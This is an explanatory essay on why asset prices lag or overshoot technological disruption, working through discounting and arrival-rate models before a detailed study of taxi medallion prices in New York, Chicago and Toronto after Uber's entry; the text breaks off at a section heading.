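# Why Asset Prices Lag or Overshoot Technological Disruption

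## What an asset price says about a coming technology

The price of an asset that earns income for many years depends on what buyers expect of those years, so people often read such prices as forecasts of what a new technology will do. These prices have responded to new technologies at very different stages. Uber, whose phone app lets passengers order a car, began operating in New York in May 2011. The city caps the number of taxi medallions, which are tradable licences to operate one taxi each. Medallions held by owner-drivers kept gaining value until the middle of 2013, as Bagchi found in *A Tale of Two Cities*. European phone companies, by contrast, bid more than $100 billion in 2000 and 2001 for licences to run third-generation (3G) mobile networks that the winners had yet to build, according to Klemperer's *How (Not) to Run Auctions* (2001).

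One price turned two years after the technology came, and the other ran ahead of it. Neither fact alone shows that anyone made a mistake. That depends on what the buyers were paying for and what they could have known at the time.

### Present value and licence rent

Money due later is worth less than money in hand, because its owner has to wait for it and may never get it. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which a buyer marks down future income for the wait and the risk. At 8 per cent, $108 due in a year is worth $100 today, and $100 due in thirty years is worth about $10. An asset's present value is the sum of all its future payments, each marked down in this way. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Understanding Asset Prices* (2013), the scientific background to that year's economics prize, derives the price of a share as the expected discounted value of its future dividends.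 Bagchi applies the same principle to the medallion, with taxi profits in place of dividends.

In 2006 San Francisco cab drivers were paying lease fees of $1,900 a month for the right to serve the city. Over thirty years those fees come to $684,000. Discounted at 8 per cent, they are worth about $259,000, which is roughly what a taxi licence should fetch if its owner could sell it. The figures come from *Taxi Services Regulation and Competition* (OECD, 2007), which the United States delegation wrote for the OECD's competition committee.

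The same paper explains why anyone would pay $1,900 a month for a permit. The right to drive a taxi has a price only because the city limits the number of licences. Each licence therefore earns more than it would under open entry, and this extra income is called the licence rent. The price of a licence is the present value of that rent, so it reflects the value of the cap directly and the value of taxi travel only indirectly. If a new service found a way around the cap, the rent could vanish even if passengers were taking more rides than ever.

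*The Transitional Gains Trap* (Tullock, 1975) argues that the gains from a protected position go to whoever holds it when the protection begins. Later buyers pay the full present value of the expected rent and earn no more than a normal return, so they lose heavily if the protection ends. For example, a driver who bought a taxi medallion in 2013 had paid in advance for decades of rent.

The medallion is a threatened asset, one whose income people expect the new technology to reduce. The 3G licence is a promised asset, one whose income depends on the new technology succeeding. Their prices provide different kinds of evidence. A threatened asset already earns income that a buyer can check, but how long that income will last is uncertain. A promised asset may earn nothing yet, so its whole price rests on expectation, and its owner often has to spend heavily before the first customer arrives.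 Shares often combine the two types. In 2000, an established phone company's share price covered both an older network that 3G might make obsolete and the customers to whom the company hoped to sell 3G.

### Five forecasts in one price

Anyone who buys an asset exposed to a new technology must judge, if only vaguely, at least five things: whether the technology will work, when it will spread, who will keep the profit, what regulators will allow, and how heavily to discount the result. The price combines these judgments into a single number, but a technology forecaster wants only the first two.

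An asset's price depends partly on how the profit from a technology is divided. A technology can succeed completely and still earn its owners only a normal return if competitors can enter freely, just as open entry makes a taxi licence worthless. Even when there is profit to keep, the price paid may reflect bargaining more than the technology. In 2000 the Swiss government sold 3G licences for 20 euros per inhabitant and the British government for 650. Klemperer, who advised the British side, judges the licences similar in value and attributes much of the gap to flawed auction designs, which let phone companies in some countries avoid bidding against each other.

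The effects of regulation and discounting on a price are harder to separate. In the Cato Institute's *Should Taxi Medallion Owners Be Compensated*, Peter Van Doren recalls a calculation he published with the economist Richard Sansing in 1994. New York taxi medallions then sold for $100,000, but the income from leasing one out forever, discounted at 5 per cent, was worth $240,000. Van Doren and Sansing thought buyers were paying less because the city might deregulate, although it had never done so since it imposed the cap on medallions in the late 1930s.

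The inference depends on the 5 per cent discount rate, though. A present value of $240,000 at that rate implies an income of $12,000 a year. Discounted at 12 per cent, the same income is worth exactly $100,000, even with no prospect of deregulation. At a rate between the two, the sale price would reflect both moderate caution about taxi income and moderate fear that the city council would deregulate. An outsider cannot tell from the price which mixture the buyers had in mind. The arithmetic and the difficulty would be the same if the threat were a new kind of taxi service rather than a change in the law.

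Changes in how heavily investors discount future dividends can also move a share price, even when nobody has changed their mind about the technology. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Trendspotting in asset markets* (2013) points out that if discounting varies over time, share prices may swing widely even when dividends are steady. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *AGI and the EMH* that if AI that serves human purposes were about to bring very fast growth, interest rates would rise, investors would discount future dividends more heavily, and share prices could fall despite the excellent news about the technology. They add that high share prices can reflect only hopes that AI will go well, and carry no information about the risk that it will kill its makers. In an appendix, *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, they call trying to extract AI expectations from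 share prices "simply futile".

That is probably too strong. One reader of the appendix proposed comparing AI shares with other shares. This helps because a general rise in discount rates lowers the price of both. It doesn't remove the problem entirely, because the same rise does more harm to shares whose income lies further in the future, and it doesn't settle who keeps the profit. But it suggests looking for pairs of assets, or dated pieces of news, where one of the five forecasts changes and most of the others stay the same.

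### Lag and overshoot

Whether a price moved too late or too far depends on what it is compared with. Adoption is the share of a market that uses the new technology at a given date. A price lags if it moves later than adoption, or later than public information warranted, and it can do one without the other. A price overshoots if it moves more than the later change in income turned out to justify.

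Suppose a ferry licence earns $10,000 a year and sells for $125,000, the present value of that income forever, discounted at 8 per cent. An unlicensed rival service starts up, and after three years it carries a fifth of the passengers. Throughout, the legislature is considering a bill to ban the rival, and everyone following the bill expects it to pass. Then the bill fails, and within a week the licence is trading at $75,000.

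The price moved almost three years late relative to adoption but on time relative to public information, because until the vote the sensible forecast was that the rival would disappear. Whether it moved by the right amount depends on the licence's future income. If the licence earns $6,000 a year, $75,000 is exactly the right price. If its income settles at $9,000, the price should have fallen by $12,500 instead of $50,000, so it overshot by a factor of four. Traders in the week of the vote could not have known which income the licence would earn.

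New York has some of the same ambiguity. The medallion price stopped rising about two years after Uber arrived, but Bagchi's figures show that taxi revenue also peaked only in 2013, so the price did not lag current income. Buyers may still have misjudged the medallion's value, which depends on future income. Cabs could be full in 2012 even as the news gave anyone paying for thirty years of fares reason to worry.

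Robert Shiller, who shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics, compared American share indexes with the dividends that companies later paid. For each past date, he calculated the present value of those later dividends. A VoxEU column describes this value as the price that a buyer with perfect foresight would have paid, given a constant discount rate. Plotted over a century, it forms a smooth line, while the actual index swings widely above and below it, so share prices appear to overshoot regularly.

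The obvious assumption to question is the constant discount rate. If investors want a higher return in some years than in others, prices should move even when dividends do not. Lars Peter Hansen, one of the three 2013 Nobel laureates in economics, tested the standard model in which discounting varies with people's consumption, and found that prices still moved more than the model predicted. Economists have since proposed richer models of how investors feel about risk in bad times, and others in which investors are too optimistic or too pessimistic. In 2013, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences thought it was too early to say how much of the price movement each explained.

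### The efficient market hypothesis

The usual reason for consulting asset prices, despite the many ways they can mislead, is the efficient market hypothesis. Fama's classic statement of it, in *Efficient Capital Markets* (1970), is that a market is efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" available information. *The Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2000), a survey from the Reserve Bank of Australia, explains that such a market does not ignore relevant information or make systematic errors. Fama sorted tests of the hypothesis by whether they concerned past prices, public announcements such as company earnings, or knowledge that only insiders have.

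Competition among traders brings information into prices. John Cochrane explains in Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, efficient markets, and the Nobel Prize* that if a price leaves out some sign of high future value, traders who notice it buy, pushing the price up until the next trader can no longer profit from that sign. Traders lose money when they misjudge a technology and can make a great deal when they see further than the rest, whereas a commentator who misjudges it may lose only a little reputation. No single trader has to be right about everything. An engineer who knows that the batteries work and a lawyer who knows that the permits will not be granted can both trade, and the price reflects some of what each knows.

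There is good evidence that the prices of listed shares quickly reflect ordinary company news. In 1969 Fama and three colleagues examined share prices around announcements of stock splits and found that they adjusted very quickly, with no predictable drift afterwards. Many later studies found the same for other kinds of announcement. Professional fund managers should profit if prices did not reflect public information, but they generally do not beat a broad unmanaged portfolio.

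It is less clear how far this applies to a technology that may be twenty years away. The effect of dividend news becomes clear within days, and traders have thousands of such announcements to learn from. Fama also listed conditions that would guarantee efficiency: trading costs nothing, information is free, and everyone agrees on what it means. He argued that a market can be efficient without them, but that each missing condition is a possible source of inefficiency. The market for a large company's shares comes fairly close to meeting the first two, but the market for taxi medallions does not. Bagchi counts 58 arm's-length sales of ordinary owner-driver medallions in New York in all of 2013, and sceptics who owned none could not act on their doubts by selling.

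If the technology is drastic enough, investors may also have little incentive to bet on it. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, a reply to Chow and colleagues, argues that a bet on the early arrival of transformative AI (AI with a large and lasting effect on living standards or on human survival) ties up the investor's capital until the money is no longer of value to them, because by then they are either dead or too rich to care. This objection is strong for bets that pay only at the end, but it applies less to a trader who expects others to adopt the same view within a few years and plans to sell to them.

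Even a perfectly efficient market can set prices that turn out to be wrong, since it is "not supposed to be clairvoyant", in Cochrane's words. If a share in a venture has a one-in-ten chance of being worth $1,000 and is otherwise worth nothing, the best possible price, ignoring discounting, is $100. That price is certain to be wrong. In hindsight, it will look too high nine times in ten and too low the tenth. Efficiency rules out consistent errors in the same direction, but detecting them requires many cases, and technologies on the scale of the railway or the internet are too rare to provide enough.

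Uber's own valuation shows how far off a sincere estimate can be. In June 2014 investors valued the company at $17 billion. A well-known commentator, cited by Bagchi, thought that far too high and gave a best estimate of $5.9 billion. Two years later investors valued it at $66 billion. That price didn't prove what Uber would earn, but it makes it harder to blame taxi owners in particular for failing to see what was coming. Fama made a similar point in a 2010 interview quoted by Econlib, saying that most bubbles are "twenty-twenty hindsight" because people are always calling prices too high and the public remembers the ones who turned out to be right.

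Fama never expected the efficient market hypothesis to be literally true, and he saw a problem with testing it that applies to every claim that a price moved too late or too far. The test needs a model of the return that investors should have required. If a price fails the test, investors may have ignored something, or the researcher may have used the wrong discount rate. So anyone who claims that a price lagged or overshot first has to estimate how far a correct price would have moved, and when.

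## How much a correct price should move before the technology arrives

That estimate starts from an asset that nothing threatens. Take a taxi licence that earns its owner $50,000 a year, in a city where buyers of licences want a return of 5 per cent. They will pay $1,000,000 for it, because $50,000 is 5 per cent of that. If they want 8 per cent but expect the income to grow by 3 per cent a year, they will still pay $1,000,000: growth provides three points of the return, and this year's income has to provide only the other five. The price therefore depends on the discount rate minus income growth. With D for yearly income, k for the discount rate minus growth, and V for present value, the formula is

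V = D/k

To keep the sums short, let the income be flat, so that k is simply the discount rate.

### An income that may end

If everyone knows that the licence will stop earning in T years, a buyer gets the unthreatened licence minus all the income after that date. On the date itself, the missing income would be worth D/k. Today each dollar of that sum is worth only e^(−kT), where e is about 2.718 and discounting runs continuously instead of once a year. Subtracting gives

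V = (D/k)(1 − e^(−kT))

At a 5 per cent discount rate, a dollar due in ten years is worth about 61 cents today. If the licence's income ends in ten years, the income lost after that is worth $607,000 today, which leaves the licence worth $393,000.

New technologies rarely come with a date. Usually buyers know at most that the disruption could come in any year, with some arrival rate h. Suppose h is 10 per cent and arrival wipes out the income for good. On average the owner then loses 10 per cent of the licence's value each year, and the income has to cover that loss as well as the 5 per cent return. It has to come to 15 per cent of the price, and $50,000 is 15 per cent of $333,000. In symbols,

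V = D/(k + h)

The same rule applies to bonds. Pennacchi's *Models of Default Risk* adds the arrival rate of default to the interest rate when valuing a bond that pays nothing after the borrower defaults.

The table shows what the $50,000 licence is worth for several waiting times, both when the arrival date is known and when arrival is random with the same average wait.

| Years until the income ends | Known date | Random date | Arrival rate |
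|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $918,000 | $714,000 | 2% |
| 20 | $632,000 | $500,000 | 5% |
| 10 | $393,000 | $333,000 | 10% |
| 5 | $221,000 | $200,000 | 20% |

A random arrival date always makes the licence worth less than a fixed date with the same average. A late arrival adds distant years of income, which are worth little today, while an early one removes nearer years, which are worth more. The difference is largest for remote threats. A disruption due in exactly fifty years takes 8 per cent off the price, while one with a 2 per cent chance of arriving each year, which also means an average wait of fifty years, takes off 29 per cent.

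Many technologies would take only part of the income. If arrival removes a share s, the licence is worth the same as two separate assets: a safe one that earns (1 − s)D forever, and a threatened one that earns sD until arrival. Adding their values and rearranging gives

V = (D/k)(k + h(1 − s))/(k + h)

If the technology has an arrival rate of 10 per cent and threatens half the licence's income, the safe half is worth $500,000 and the threatened half about $167,000, so the licence should sell for about $667,000.

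### How much of the loss comes in advance

When buyers first learn of a 10 per cent arrival rate, the price of a licence that the disruption would make worthless drops from $1,000,000 to $333,000. If nothing else changes, the price stays there until the disruption arrives, then falls to zero, so two-thirds of the loss comes before arrival. In general, the share of the loss that comes before arrival is h/(k + h), whatever share of the income is at stake. With an arrival rate of 2 per cent, it is only 29 per cent.

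A correct price can collapse on the day a long-expected technology arrives. It may hardly move for a decade before that, because the odds of disruption stay the same from year to year. If the arrival date is known, the price of a licence with twenty years left instead slides from $632,000 to $393,000 over ten years, and reaches zero without any sudden drop. Most real cases probably fall between these two, because news keeps changing the odds. If a successful trial of a rival service raises the arrival rate from 2 to 10 per cent, the price should fall by more than half before any passenger has switched.

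*Fighting for Fares* (Garnham and Stacey, 2022) builds a fuller model of this kind for Toronto taxi licences, which uses a 5 per cent discount rate and allows for the time it takes to find a buyer. UberX, Uber's service using drivers with no taxi licence, reached Toronto in September 2014. In the model, buyers see no threat until Uber opens a limousine service in the city in March 2012, and from then on they expect UberX in two and a half years on average. The simulated price starts at C$248,923 and falls by C$87,998 in one quarter, more than two years before UberX launches. If buyers instead expect UberX in four years on average, the first fall is still C$80,375, so learning that the threat exists affects the price far more than a modest delay in its arrival.

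The simple formula gives nearly the same split. An average wait of two and a half years means an arrival rate of 40 per cent a year, so 89 per cent of the loss comes before the launch. When Garnham and Stacey simulate the loss of fares alone, the price falls by $90,525, of which only about $12,000 comes after the launch. They attribute the rest of the decline in Toronto prices mainly to Uber offering drivers an alternative to owning a licence.

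The model is some evidence of how a well-informed price would have behaved, but it doesn't show what Toronto's buyers believed. In the model, they expect a wait equal to the one that occurred, which nobody could have known in 2012, and the parameters guarantee that the first and last prices match the real ones.

### What hides a threat, and what imitates one

A growing threat may not show in the price if current income is rising. Suppose the licence's income climbs from $50,000 to $70,000 a year while the arrival rate rises from 2 to 4.8 per cent. The price is $714,000 before and after, even though the threat has more than doubled. The price divided by yearly income does change, falling from about 14 to about 10.

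In Toronto the average licence price fell by 69 per cent between the year to March 2012 and the year to March 2018, while the average monthly lease payment fell by 37 per cent, from $1,392 to $871. The price therefore dropped from about fifteen years' worth of lease payments to a little over seven. Buyers had cut the value they put on future payments by more than current payments had fallen, but the ratio alone doesn't show whether they feared further losses or wanted a higher return for some other reason.

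A fall in the discount rate can also hide a growing threat. Suppose driverless cars would take half of the licence's income, and the arrival rate doubles from 5 to 10 per cent. With k at 5 per cent, the price should fall from $750,000 to $667,000. But if k drops to 4 per cent at the same time, perhaps because interest rates have fallen, the price rises to $804,000. Someone watching only the price would conclude that buyers had stopped worrying about driverless cars.

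Even with no threat, a rise in k from 5 to 6 per cent lowers the price from $1,000,000 to $833,000. That is a bigger fall than a 10 per cent arrival rate would cause if the technology took only a fifth of the income. For a promised asset, uncertainty about growth can also raise the value.

The arrival rate in a price reflects both the probability of arrival and how much people would mind the loss, and they mind losing money more when they would already be poor. A driver who would lose both job and licence to driverless cars might count each dollar lost then as two. That driver would treat a 5 per cent arrival rate as 10 per cent, and pay $333,000 for the licence instead of $500,000. Pennacchi uses a similarly weighted rate for bonds, which includes extra return for the default itself and for the risk that default becomes more likely.

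The weighting raises the price of an asset that gains from the same event. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models a sudden AI breakthrough that hurts ordinary households, who cannot buy some of the AI companies' equity. They value a payoff in that event so highly that the AI shares they can buy carry a premium, which largely disappears once they can also buy the restricted equity. If the breakthrough would hurt households severely enough, no finite price clears the market. Anyone who infers the odds of driverless cars from a medallion's price has to decide how much of the result comes from this weighting.

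### The selection effect

Suppose that 100 licences in 100 cities each face an independent 20 per cent chance of becoming worthless within the year. Those that survive will be worth $1,000,000. Ignoring the year's income and discounting, each licence should sell for $800,000 today. A year later, about 20 are worthless and about 80 have recovered to $1,000,000.

Every price was correct, and a buyer of all 100 licences would have broken even, losing $16 million on the 20 that became worthless and gaining $16 million on the 80 that survived. Yet an accurate history could make buyers look slow or panicky, depending on which licences it covered. Someone writing about disruption will study the 20, where buyers look slow because each price had fallen by only a fifth before the licence became worthless, although the danger was public knowledge. If the subject is technology scares, the writer will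 study the 80 and conclude that buyers panic, because every price fell by $200,000 over a danger that came to nothing.

In hindsight, buyers of New York taxi medallions look too pessimistic in 1994, if Van Doren and Sansing were right that buyers then feared deregulation, and too optimistic in 2013.

Long quiet periods mislead in the same way. A licence that sells for $333,000 because of a 10 per cent arrival rate pays its owner 15 per cent a year until the disruption arrives. It has better than a one-in-three chance of lasting ten years, and if it does, the original price will seem to have been far too low. Economists call this a peso problem, after the Mexican currency. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's *Understanding Asset Values* (2000) explains that prices which allow for an extreme possibility can make a market look flawed when it isn't. *Volatility tests and efficient markets*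 (Cochrane, 1991) raises the possibility that the price swings left unexplained by Shiller's comparison of share prices with later dividends could reflect changing fears of something that never happened in the period, such as losing a war.

The early months of the COVID-19 pandemic may be an example. American shares fell by about 30 per cent. *Rare Events and Financial Markets*, written at the time for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, interpreted the fall as investors pricing in an event worse than the Great Depression. No depression followed and shares recovered, but one recovery isn't enough to determine whether investors had panicked or had sensibly priced a disaster that might have happened.

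Choosing cases by a rule that ignores how they ended avoids this problem. Greenwood, Shleifer and You did this for booms in *Bubbles for Fama* (2017). They took every US industry since 1928 whose shares had returned at least 100 per cent in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. Of the 40 cases, 21 fell by 40 per cent or more within the next two years. Histories of bubbles mostly cover booms that burst. Health-sector shares more than doubled between 1976 and 1978, then rose by over 65 per cent a year for three more years, and few people remember them as a bubble. Across all 40 cases, the average return over the next two years was about zero, no worse than the market's.

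Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026), in *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, repeated the exercise with a separate set of industries from 1871 to 1938 and extended the later data to 2024. They found 52 booms in the first set and 48 in the second, and in both the average price was roughly flat afterwards. Industries whose shares had halved in a year relative to the market also earned close to the market return afterwards, on average, which suggests that investors had not, on the whole, marked them down too far.

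There are fewer cases for whole stock markets. Goetzmann (2015), in *Bubble Investing*, found that only about 10 per cent of the doublings in a worldwide sample gave back their gains. In the United States, Goetzmann and colleagues count 65 months since 1792 in which the market had doubled over the previous three years. Ten of them were followed by a complete reversal within five years and seven by a further doubling, but these overlapping months may come from only one or two separate episodes. A new technology that threatens all 100 licences at once creates the same difficulty, because the licences survive or fail together and an observer learns about as much as from a single licence.

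### Predictable returns as the test

If the 100 licences had sold for $900,000 each, a buyer of the whole set would have paid $90 million for assets that ended up worth $80 million. Anyone who knew the odds could have predicted that 11 per cent loss. At $600,000 each, the buyer could have expected a gain of 33 per cent. A price that is wrong on average therefore leads to later returns that somebody could have forecast.

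Cochrane shows that Shiller's finding of excessive price swings is equivalent to finding that high prices forecast low returns. When a share is expensive relative to its dividend, either dividends will grow quickly or the buyer's return will be low, unless the price-dividend ratio keeps rising forever. So if high prices do not forecast dividend growth, they must forecast low returns. Fama's problem of the unknown discount rate remains, since low returns may be all that investors required. In a later blog post, Cochrane (2020) adds that a large gap between the market price and a value based on a researcher's own income forecast does not prove much, because buyers may know things that the forecast leaves out.

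A predictable crash is weaker evidence of mispricing than it seems, because a price can be fair even when ruin is likely, as it is for a licence with a high arrival rate. Greenwood and colleagues found that the chance of a crash rises with the size of the boom, from 20 per cent for industries that have beaten the market by 50 per cent over two years to 80 per cent for those that have beaten it by 150 per cent. But the industries that did crash had first risen by another 30 per cent on average, and others never crashed.

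Other signs did predict low returns: rising volatility, heavy issuance of new shares, unusually strong gains among young companies, and an accelerating price rise. By combining these signs with past returns, an investor could have beaten a portfolio of all industries by ten percentage points or more over two years or longer. This is reasonable evidence of mispricing, though the sample is small, and four of its 40 booms were parts of the same technology boom in the late 1990s. Volatility and share issuance also helped predict crashes in foreign markets, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

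The best evidence on threatened assets comes from Ma's *Technological Obsolescence*, which measures how fast a company's technology is ageing. Ma counts how often other inventors still cite the older patents that the company's own patents cite. If the count drops from 1,000 to 900, the company's technological base has lost a tenth of its relevance. Shares in the US companies with the fastest-ageing technology later returned about 7 per cent a year less than shares in those with the slowest-ageing technology, and standard adjustments for risk do not remove the difference. A lower discount rate could explain the low returns, but not why analysts also overestimated the ageing companies' future profits.

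The prices of these companies therefore appear to have lagged public information. Anyone could read the patent records, but few investors would have thought to count citations. Ma's result concerns gradual decline, averaged over many companies and years, and is weaker evidence about an asset such as a taxi medallion, which a single rival can undermine in a few years.

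## The fall of taxi medallion prices after Uber

New York's taxi medallions date from the Great Depression, when unemployed workers took up driving and at least 16,900 taxis were competing for passengers. In 1937 the city passed the Haas Act, which let existing owners keep their licences but capped the total at 13,595. Some owners let theirs lapse, and by the 1940s only 11,787 were left. The city issued no more until 1996, according to the Taxi Medallion Task Force (2020), a panel that the City Council set up. A medallion cost $10 in 1937 and about $100,000 in 1985.

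The law recognised two kinds of medallion. An independent medallion belonged to one person, and for many years anyone who bought one after January 1990 had to drive the cab for about 200 nine-hour shifts a year. Corporate medallions came in groups of two or more, and their owners could lease the cabs to other drivers. In the sales Bagchi studied, that freedom added about $200,000 to the price.

### How Uber avoided the cap

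The medallion cap covered only part of the trade. By 1987 the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission had made medallion taxis remove their dispatch radios and pick up only passengers who hailed them in the street. Pre-booked trips went to other services, including "black cars", which mostly drove business clients and whose number the city did not limit. Uber's passengers book through an app and pay without cash, so its cars counted as black cars. *Regulatory Distortion* (Anil and Ellison, 2017) describes the same gap in most U.S. cities, which defined a taxi as a car that passengers could hail in the street or find at a cab stand, and applied lighter rules or none to cars booked ahead.

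Uber could expand without buying medallions because its drivers used for-hire vehicles licensed outside the medallion system. New York had roughly 60,000 of these vehicles in 2015 and about 130,000 by March 2018, compared with fewer than 14,000 medallion taxis. The city did not cap their number until 2018. Medallion taxis kept their exclusive right to street hails in most of Manhattan, but passengers could now book a car on their phones instead.

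### Prices in New York and Chicago

Uber launched in New York in May 2011 with black cars. Its cheaper service, UberX, almost certainly followed in July 2012. Uber's announcement, *Choice is a beautiful thing* (2012), introduced UberX that month in San Francisco and New York only, and The Next Web's *Here's what to expect from an UberX hybrid ride* (2012) described it as a private test that same week. Bagchi dates UberX to September 2011.

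Even UberX did not undercut New York's taxis at first. When Uber cut its fares in July 2014, its New York manager said customers kept telling the company that a taxi was "still the best deal" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Uber reduces N Y car share fares*, 2014). Chicago's taxis faced cheaper competition a year earlier. UberX started there in April 2013, and by early June Uber was advertising it as cheaper than a taxi (Uber, 2013).

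To find the market prices of medallions, Bagchi started with the 3,237 New York medallion transfers between May 2009 and December 2016. Most were transfers between relatives, partnership splits or estate settlements, recorded at $0 or $1. Excluding them left 1,163 sales. Bagchi also dropped 60 transfers of company stock, which often cover only part of a medallion, and 25 sales of medallions that require a wheelchair-accessible or low-emission car, leaving 1,078 sales. For Chicago, which has only one kind of medallion, a similar filter left 3,278 sales from 2007 to 2016.

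The table shows Bagchi's median prices, with the number of sales in brackets.

| Year | New York, independent | New York, corporate | Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $570,000 (88) | $750,000 (59) | $173,000 (479) |
| 2010 | $610,000 (169) | $775,000 (105) | $183,000 (354) |
| 2011 | $670,000 (186) | $950,000 (63) | $235,000 (372) |
| 2012 | $705,000 (107) | $1,000,000 (55) | $347,000 (507) |
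| 2013 | $925,000 (58) | $1,200,000 (21) | $357,000 (361) |
| 2014 | $980,000 (50) | $1,175,000 (34) | $325,000 (89) |
| 2015 | $715,000 (16) | $875,000 (18) | $252,000 (12) |
| 2016 | $570,000 (25) | $625,000 (24) | $60,000 (30) |

The median quarterly price of an independent medallion in New York rose until the second quarter of 2013, stayed near $1 million for a year, and dropped from $960,000 to $840,000 in the last quarter of 2014. The corporate median fell from $1.2 million to $950,000 in that same quarter. By the end of 2016 the independent median was $525,000, though only six medallions sold that quarter. Chicago's largest quarterly drop came later, at the start of 2016, when the median fell from $194,000 to $50,000.

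New York medallion prices lagged adoption only slightly, falling sharply within months of Uber's attempt to become cheaper than a taxi. They appear to have lagged public information by longer. Uber's plan to undercut taxi fares with UberX was visible in Chicago from June 2013, yet New York buyers were still paying about $1.2 million for a corporate medallion a year later. Chicago prices lagged adoption more clearly, since the median fell by only 9 per cent in 2014.

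### What moved with the price

Bagchi compared monthly average medallion prices in New York with four factors that should affect a medallion's present value: the fares that taxis collected, the interest rate on medallion loans, drivers' hourly wages, and Google searches for "Uber". Bagchi used the searches as a proxy for Uber's adoption because the company did not have to report its trips until 2015. After trip records began, the correlation between searches and trips was about 0.75.

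Searches for Uber, scaled so that the busiest month equals 100, averaged 9 in 2013 and 86 in 2016. Bagchi estimates that this rise was associated with a fall of about $275,000 in the price of an independent medallion, about four-fifths of the actual fall. Medallion prices were much less closely linked to current fares. The city's taxis took in about $5.6 million a day, and a $1 million drop in daily fares was associated with a medallion price only about $21,000 lower. We would expect this pattern if buyers cared mainly about future fares and used Uber's popularity to predict them.

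The same pattern could arise even if Uber did not cause the fall, because searches for Uber rose in the same years that lenders withdrew from medallions. In Chicago, the method attributes a drop of about $320,000 to Uber, which is more than medallions there actually lost. The estimated effect of the loan rate also seems too large. A rise of about three-quarters of a percentage point is associated with a fall of $200,000, or 29 per cent of the average price. If the discount rate rose by that much from 5 per cent, the present value of a flat income would fall by only about 13 per cent. The loan rate may partly reflect how freely lenders were lending, which Bagchi did not measure separately.

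### Toronto's lease payments

Until 2016, Toronto recorded what drivers paid to lease a taxi licence. Those payments measure the licence rent directly, regardless of loan conditions, so their 37 per cent fall is hard to blame on lenders.

Garnham and Stacey based their model on how Toronto's 5,000 taxi licences are sold. There is no exchange, so buyers and sellers find each other by word of mouth or through online classified advertisements and then bargain. Finding a buyer takes about five and a half months on average. In the model, the buyer and seller split the gain from the trade equally, so the price depends on what each could do instead of trading. Uber lowers the price by taking fares and by giving drivers an alternative to driving a taxi, which makes sellers more eager to leave the industry and buyers less eager to join it.

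By the year to March 2018, the average price had fallen to C$77,000. In the model, lost fares alone account for 53 per cent of the fall and the new alternative alone accounts for 35 per cent. The remaining 12 per cent occurs only when both are present, because some buyers then leave the market.

The 53 per cent is the most reliable of these figures because it is based largely on recorded lease payments. Garnham and Stacey had no direct measure of how much Uber improved drivers' alternatives, so they chose a value that made the final price match the actual one. The other 47 per cent would therefore include the effect of anything else that lowered Toronto prices, such as scarcer loans.

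Garnham and Stacey also estimated what an 18-month delay to UberX would have been worth to owners in 2012. Each owner would have gained C$4,455 if both effects came later, or C$8,458 if owners merely expected to lose fares later. They estimate that owners together would have been willing to pay over C$40 million, which fits the larger figure; the smaller one gives about C$22 million. Either total would pay for a lot of lobbying, but each owner's share was only 2 to 3 per cent of the licence's price.

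### Few sales and misleading averages

In that model, the price drops as soon as buyers learn of the threat. But when Anil and Ellison plotted medallion prices in six US cities, they found that prices levelled off soon after Uber entered and collapsed later, while the number of sales dropped dramatically, often before the price did. The clearest example is Chicago, where sales fell from 507 in 2012 to 89 in 2014 and 12 in 2015, so for two years the city's apparently steady price was based on fewer and fewer deals.

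Anil and Ellison suggest that uncertainty made people hesitate. Debt gave owners another reason to wait. Someone who owes $800,000 on a medallion and sells it for $600,000 has to find the other $200,000 at once, while an owner who keeps it can hope for a recovery. If owners wait and buyers will pay only $600,000, no sale takes place, and the last recorded price is still the old one. In Boston in late 2014, the latest sale was at $561,000, but a spokeswoman for the city's drivers had heard of owners offering medallions at $425,000 and finding no buyers.

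By contrast, medallion sales in Toronto rose from 71 in the year before Uber arrived to 295 in the year to March 2018. Garnham and Stacey think that some buyers and sellers may have held back until the city council voted on legalising Uber in March 2016. If so, trading was low because people could not yet agree on a price, and it rose once they knew the rules.

New York's official figures also hid the fall because the commission left out of its monthly average any sale more than $10,000 below the previous month's average. The rule was meant to screen out transfers between relatives, and it did little harm while prices rose. When prices fell, however, the published average could not drop by more than $10,000 a month, and if every sale was below the cutoff, none counted. The New York Times discovered this in November 2014, in an article available as VI Consortium's *As Uber Continues To See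 Rapid Growth, Taxi Medallion Price Plummets* (2014). The commission had been reporting roughly stable prices since a record of $1.05 million in June 2013, but the newspaper's own average for October 2014 was $872,000, down 17 per cent from the peak.

The regulator therefore misinformed buyers who relied on its official average medallion price in the summer of 2014. But better statistics would have shown the fall only about a year earlier, because prices had not fallen before the middle of 2013.

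### Faith in the street hail

Many people in the trade also thought New York was safer from Uber than other cities. Uber's cars could not legally answer a street hail, and its New York drivers needed a commission licence and commercial insurance. Manhattan is dense enough that a passenger can often get a taxi by walking to the corner. Bagchi notes a finding that supports this view. In other large cities, UberX drivers spent a much larger share of their time carrying passengers than taxi drivers did, but in New York the shares were about equal.

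Lawmakers' response was also uncertain, so a medallion buyer could reasonably hope for protection. In 2014 the Illinois legislature passed strict rules for services such as Uber, but the governor vetoed them. The next year New York's mayor tried and failed to cap the number of for-hire vehicles. In 2016 Uber left Austin, Texas, over a fingerprinting rule.

In June 2013 New York State's highest court upheld a plan for green taxis, which can take street hails outside central Manhattan. Medallion prices stopped rising at about the same time. But green taxis are unlikely to explain much of the later fall, because about nine in ten yellow-taxi trips begin in Manhattan, mostly in the area where green taxis can't take street hails.

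The city had its own interest in high prices. It auctioned 400 new medallions between November 2013 and March 2014, for about $359 million. In the last auction, wheelchair-accessible corporate medallions sold for an average of $1,164,378 each. A city pamphlet from that year graphed rising medallion prices under the heading "It's Better than the Stock Market", according to iNFOnews' *Panel says 'mission-driven' investors should help cabbies*. Forty per cent of the people who bought independent medallions in February 2014 later filed for bankruptcy.

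### Loans against a rising price

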